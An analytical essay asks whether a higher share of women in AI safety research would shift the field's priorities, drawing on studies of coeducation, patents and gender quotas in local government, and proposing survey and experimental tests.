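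Boardrooms are only loosely comparable to the AI safety field, and selection into a profession doesn't always shrink gender gaps. McClain and colleagues found wider gender gaps among AI experts than among the public. The next women to join might also differ from those already in the field. A field that is 10% women could probably reach 50% only by recruiting in new places, such as law schools or public health departments. Its views might then change a lot, though partly because of the recruits' training rather than their sex.

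### How a small change could have a large effect

The composition effect measures opinion, and a field's agenda can change by much more or much less than its members' average opinion.

Suppose a research group votes on its priorities and spends its whole budget on the winner. If 45% of the men and 60% of the women would put present-day harms first, and everyone else would choose extinction risk, raising the share of women from 30% to 40% would increase the vote for present-day harms from 49.5% to 51%. That 1.5-point change would move the entire budget from extinction risk to present-day harms.

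The result flips only because the vote was close. If 30% of the men and 45% of the women prioritized present-day harms, extinction risk would win even in an all-female group. Most funders also divide their money among several causes, so a small change in opinion would usually move some of their spending rather than all of it.

Major donors have far more say over AI safety spending than junior researchers do. In a hypothetical field, funders are all men and have 60% of the influence over the agenda, while everyone else shares the remaining 40%. Raising the share of women among non-funders from 10% to 50% would raise women's share of total influence from 4% to 20%. With a gender gap of ten points, the influence-weighted average would move by 1.6 points, less than half of what the simple formula gives. Replacing half of the funders with women would move it by three points even if the rest of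 the field stayed the same, so a few appointments could have a larger effect than years of recruitment.

A small minority may also stay silent. Suppose every woman on a team of five has noticed a harm that the men have missed, but mentions it only if another woman is there to back her up. If the field is 10% women and teams form at random, 8% of teams will discuss the harm. At 30% women, 47% will, and at 50%, 81% will, so a fivefold increase in women's share produces a tenfold increase in teams discussing the harm. If one woman were enough to raise the subject, 41% of teams would discuss it at 10% women, so the effect of recruitment depends heavily on how willing a lone woman is to speak.

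A field's early research priorities can also persist after the people who set them leave, even if its sex ratio becomes more balanced. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 mentors study the inner workings of AI models and 20 study policy, and each trains one newcomer in their own subject. The next generation will also be split 80 to 20, even if half of the newcomers are women and most of those women would have preferred policy. How often this happens depends on whether established researchers change subject, and there is some good evidence on that from American universities.

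### Researchers who changed their topics

Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, used these changes to test whether women's presence affects what academics study. They searched paper titles and abstracts for words related to gender, then compared each university's output before and after the change with that of universities that switched at other times. The universities switched mainly for financial reasons, as applications were falling, so a growing interest in gender among professors is unlikely to explain both the switch and the papers.

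Three to six years after the switch, women made up 28% of graduating students and the university was publishing 44% more papers related to gender. The change in the faculty's sex ratio accounted for only 6% of this increase, and the other 94% came from changes in how much male and female researchers each wrote about gender. Men alone accounted for 65%. Some of those men were new arrivals already interested in the subject, but researchers who had been there before the switch also wrote 57% more such papers after it.

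Roy Schafer, a psychologist at Yale, may have been one of them. His female students challenged him on Freud's views of women, and four years after Yale admitted them he published a paper on the problems with those views. There were also more practical reasons for the increase. Psychologists often used undergraduates as experimental subjects, and in psychology the increase was concentrated in experimental work. Researchers also began to write more papers with female colleagues.

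The composition formula holds everyone's views fixed, so in this case it would have left out nearly all of the effect. A few women in an AI safety team might similarly lead the men to study harms they had overlooked.

However, a 44% increase in a rare topic is small relative to all research. The typical university in the study had been publishing about four gender-related papers a year out of 128, and the switch added 1.8, raising the topic's share from about 3% to less than 5%. If AI safety responded similarly, it would publish more on sexual deepfakes or on models that work worse for women, while the rest of its agenda could stay almost unchanged. The study gives no reason to expect a change in how researchers judge the chance of extinction, which is not a question about gender. AI safety also has some women already, whereas these universities went from nearly all-male classes to substantial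 numbers of women within a few years.

Patents show a similar link between inventors' gender and the problems they work on. According to IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented*, a study of more than 430,000 American biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers, wrote for HealthyWomen that they used National Library of Medicine software to label each patent's focus as female, male or neutral. The pattern appeared even within narrow areas of invention, so it is not solely because more women work in fields such as gynaecology.

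These patents are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the switch to coeducation, because women may choose employers who already want products for women. But they allow a comparison between leaders and other team members. An earlier analysis, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020), found that research areas with ten percentage points more female inventors had 1.2 points more patents focused on women. The relationship held only for teams led by women. Areas with more women in supporting roles produced no more of these patents than other areas did.

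If the 1.2-point figure applied to AI safety, increasing women's share of the field from 10% to 50% would raise the share of work focused on women by 4.8 points, a large change for a neglected topic. But it would require women to lead teams, and MATS had only one female mentor for every 12 male mentors in winter 2023–24.

### Leaders and ordinary members

Evidence from coeducation differs from evidence from patents on whether women need authority to change an agenda. The female undergraduates had almost no authority, yet their professors changed topics. Studies of local government help answer this question because some countries have reserved leadership posts for women, while others have only required more female candidates.

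From the mid-1990s, Indian states reserved a third of village council headships for women, choosing the councils by an effectively random procedure. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared reserved and unreserved councils in a sample of 265 from West Bengal and Rajasthan. Because the selection was effectively random, any consistent difference between the two groups probably resulted from the reservation.

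The female heads spent more on what women had asked for. In West Bengal, drinking water made up 31% of women's requests for public works and 17% of men's. Villages with reserved councils had built or repaired an average of 24 water facilities, compared with 15 elsewhere. Roads are an even better test, because women asked for better roads more often than men did in West Bengal but less often in Rajasthan. Under female heads, roads were better in West Bengal and worse in Rajasthan. Irrigation didn't fit the pattern. Men in West Bengal asked for it far more often than women did, but female heads didn't significantly reduce investment in it.

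Some evidence also supported the idea that a minority stays silent. In West Bengal, women had brought a request or complaint to the council in the previous six months in 20% of villages with reserved councils and 11% of the others. Women also made up a larger share of attendance at village meetings under reserved councils, though still only about 10%. In Rajasthan, having a female head made no clear difference to either measure.

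West Bengal had earlier reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women. Women's share of councillors rose to 36%, but only 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as head, and observers considered the reform a disappointment.

Spain's experience was similar. From 2007 it required each party's candidate list to be at least 40% women and at least 40% men in towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants, and it later extended the rule to towns with more than 3,000. In *Can Gender Quotas in Candidate Lists Empower Women?*, Bagues and Campa (2020) compared towns just above these limits with towns just below them, which should otherwise be similar. The quotas raised women's share of council seats by four percentage points, from about a third. Over three elections, Bagues and Campa found no significant effect on the number of women leading parties or serving as mayor, or on how towns spent their budgets.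 The share of the budget spent on areas that women cared about more than men did rose by about one percentage point (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2).

If male and female councillors disagreed by ten points on some question, a four-point rise in women's share would move the council's average opinion by 0.4 points, which is too small an effect for the study to have detected in a town's budget. Bagues and Campa also found that Spanish men and women had fairly similar priorities, which would make the effect smaller still. The null result therefore fits the composition formula well, but it doesn't show what would happen if women's share rose by 40 points or if women ran the councils.

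American cities provide a better test of leadership. *Does Gender Matter for Political Leadership?* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2011) used data from more than 5,500 mayoral elections held between 1950 and 2005 to compare cities where a woman narrowly beat a man with cities where a woman narrowly lost to one. Female mayors did not significantly change the size of city government, how it divided its spending and staff, or the crime rate. A lack of authority can't explain this result, because all the mayors in the study had real executive power.

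American mayors may have little room to do what they want, because they need the votes of moderates and because residents and businesses can move to another city if taxes rise. *Do Political Parties Matter?* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2007) had earlier found that a mayor's party made no difference to the size of government, its spending or crime. Given that result, it is not surprising that a mayor's gender doesn't change a city's budget either.

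A philanthropic funder of AI safety has more freedom than an American mayor because it has no voters to please and can drop a research area if its staff change their minds. In that respect it is more like an Indian village head, so who runs it could matter a great deal. But women in the Indian villages had clear practical reasons to want different things from men, because they fetched the water. Nobody has found a comparably clear difference between men and women who work in AI safety, so putting women in charge would not necessarily change which risks the field studied.

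### Tests within AI safety

Researchers could estimate the effect of a different sex ratio without collecting new data, by reweighting any survey of the field that recorded gender so that women's answers counted for half of the total. They could start with the Delphi study of AI risks, if its public files include gender. Women were 28% of the men and women who took part, so the average score for each risk would move by only 0.22 times the gap between women's and men's averages. Even a small shift could change the order of risks with nearly equal scores.

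Reweighting can't show whether women's presence changes men's views. To test that, researchers could copy Truffa and Wong's method and follow male mentors at programmes such as MATS, comparing the topics of each mentor's papers before and after women first joined his team. But mentors who were already becoming interested in new subjects might attract more women, so a change in topics wouldn't prove that the women caused it. MATS could avoid this problem by drawing lots whenever a man and a woman were equally good candidates for the same place.

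The study would have to be large. If 10% of papers dealt with the relevant topics and the arrival of women raised that share by 44%, to 14.4%, as in the universities, researchers would need about 860 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Silva and Oduro found only 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences over six years. Surveying mentors about what they plan to study next would be quicker but would provide weaker evidence than their papers.

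Funders could test their decisions for gender bias by concealing applicants' gender from a random half of reviewers. If women's proposals scored higher when reviewers didn't know the applicant's gender, that would be good evidence of bias against women. It would be evidence of a biased agenda only if the proposals that gained were also on different topics from the others. Concealment is difficult in a small field, where reviewers may recognise a project from its description, so funders should ask them afterwards to guess each applicant's gender.

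Comparing teams led by men with teams led by women would show whether a leader's sex matters in AI safety as it seems to in biomedical patents. Researchers should match the teams on their leaders' degrees, seniority, employer and research area, then compare the harms they study. They should also compare the teams without matching on research area, because the choice of area may be part of the effect. If team leaders had the same sex ratio as MATS mentors, a sample of 130 teams would include only about ten led by women, so researchers would have to combine several programmes or years.

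An experiment with grant panels could test the voting and silence models together. A funder could randomly assign reviewers to panels of five with either one woman or three, and give every panel the same proposals. Reviewers would score the proposals privately, then discuss them and agree on a ranking. The private scores would show how far men and women disagree. If a lone woman's favourite proposals ranked lower than her private scores would predict, and this didn't happen on panels with three women, the funder would know that it was losing information its reviewers already had.
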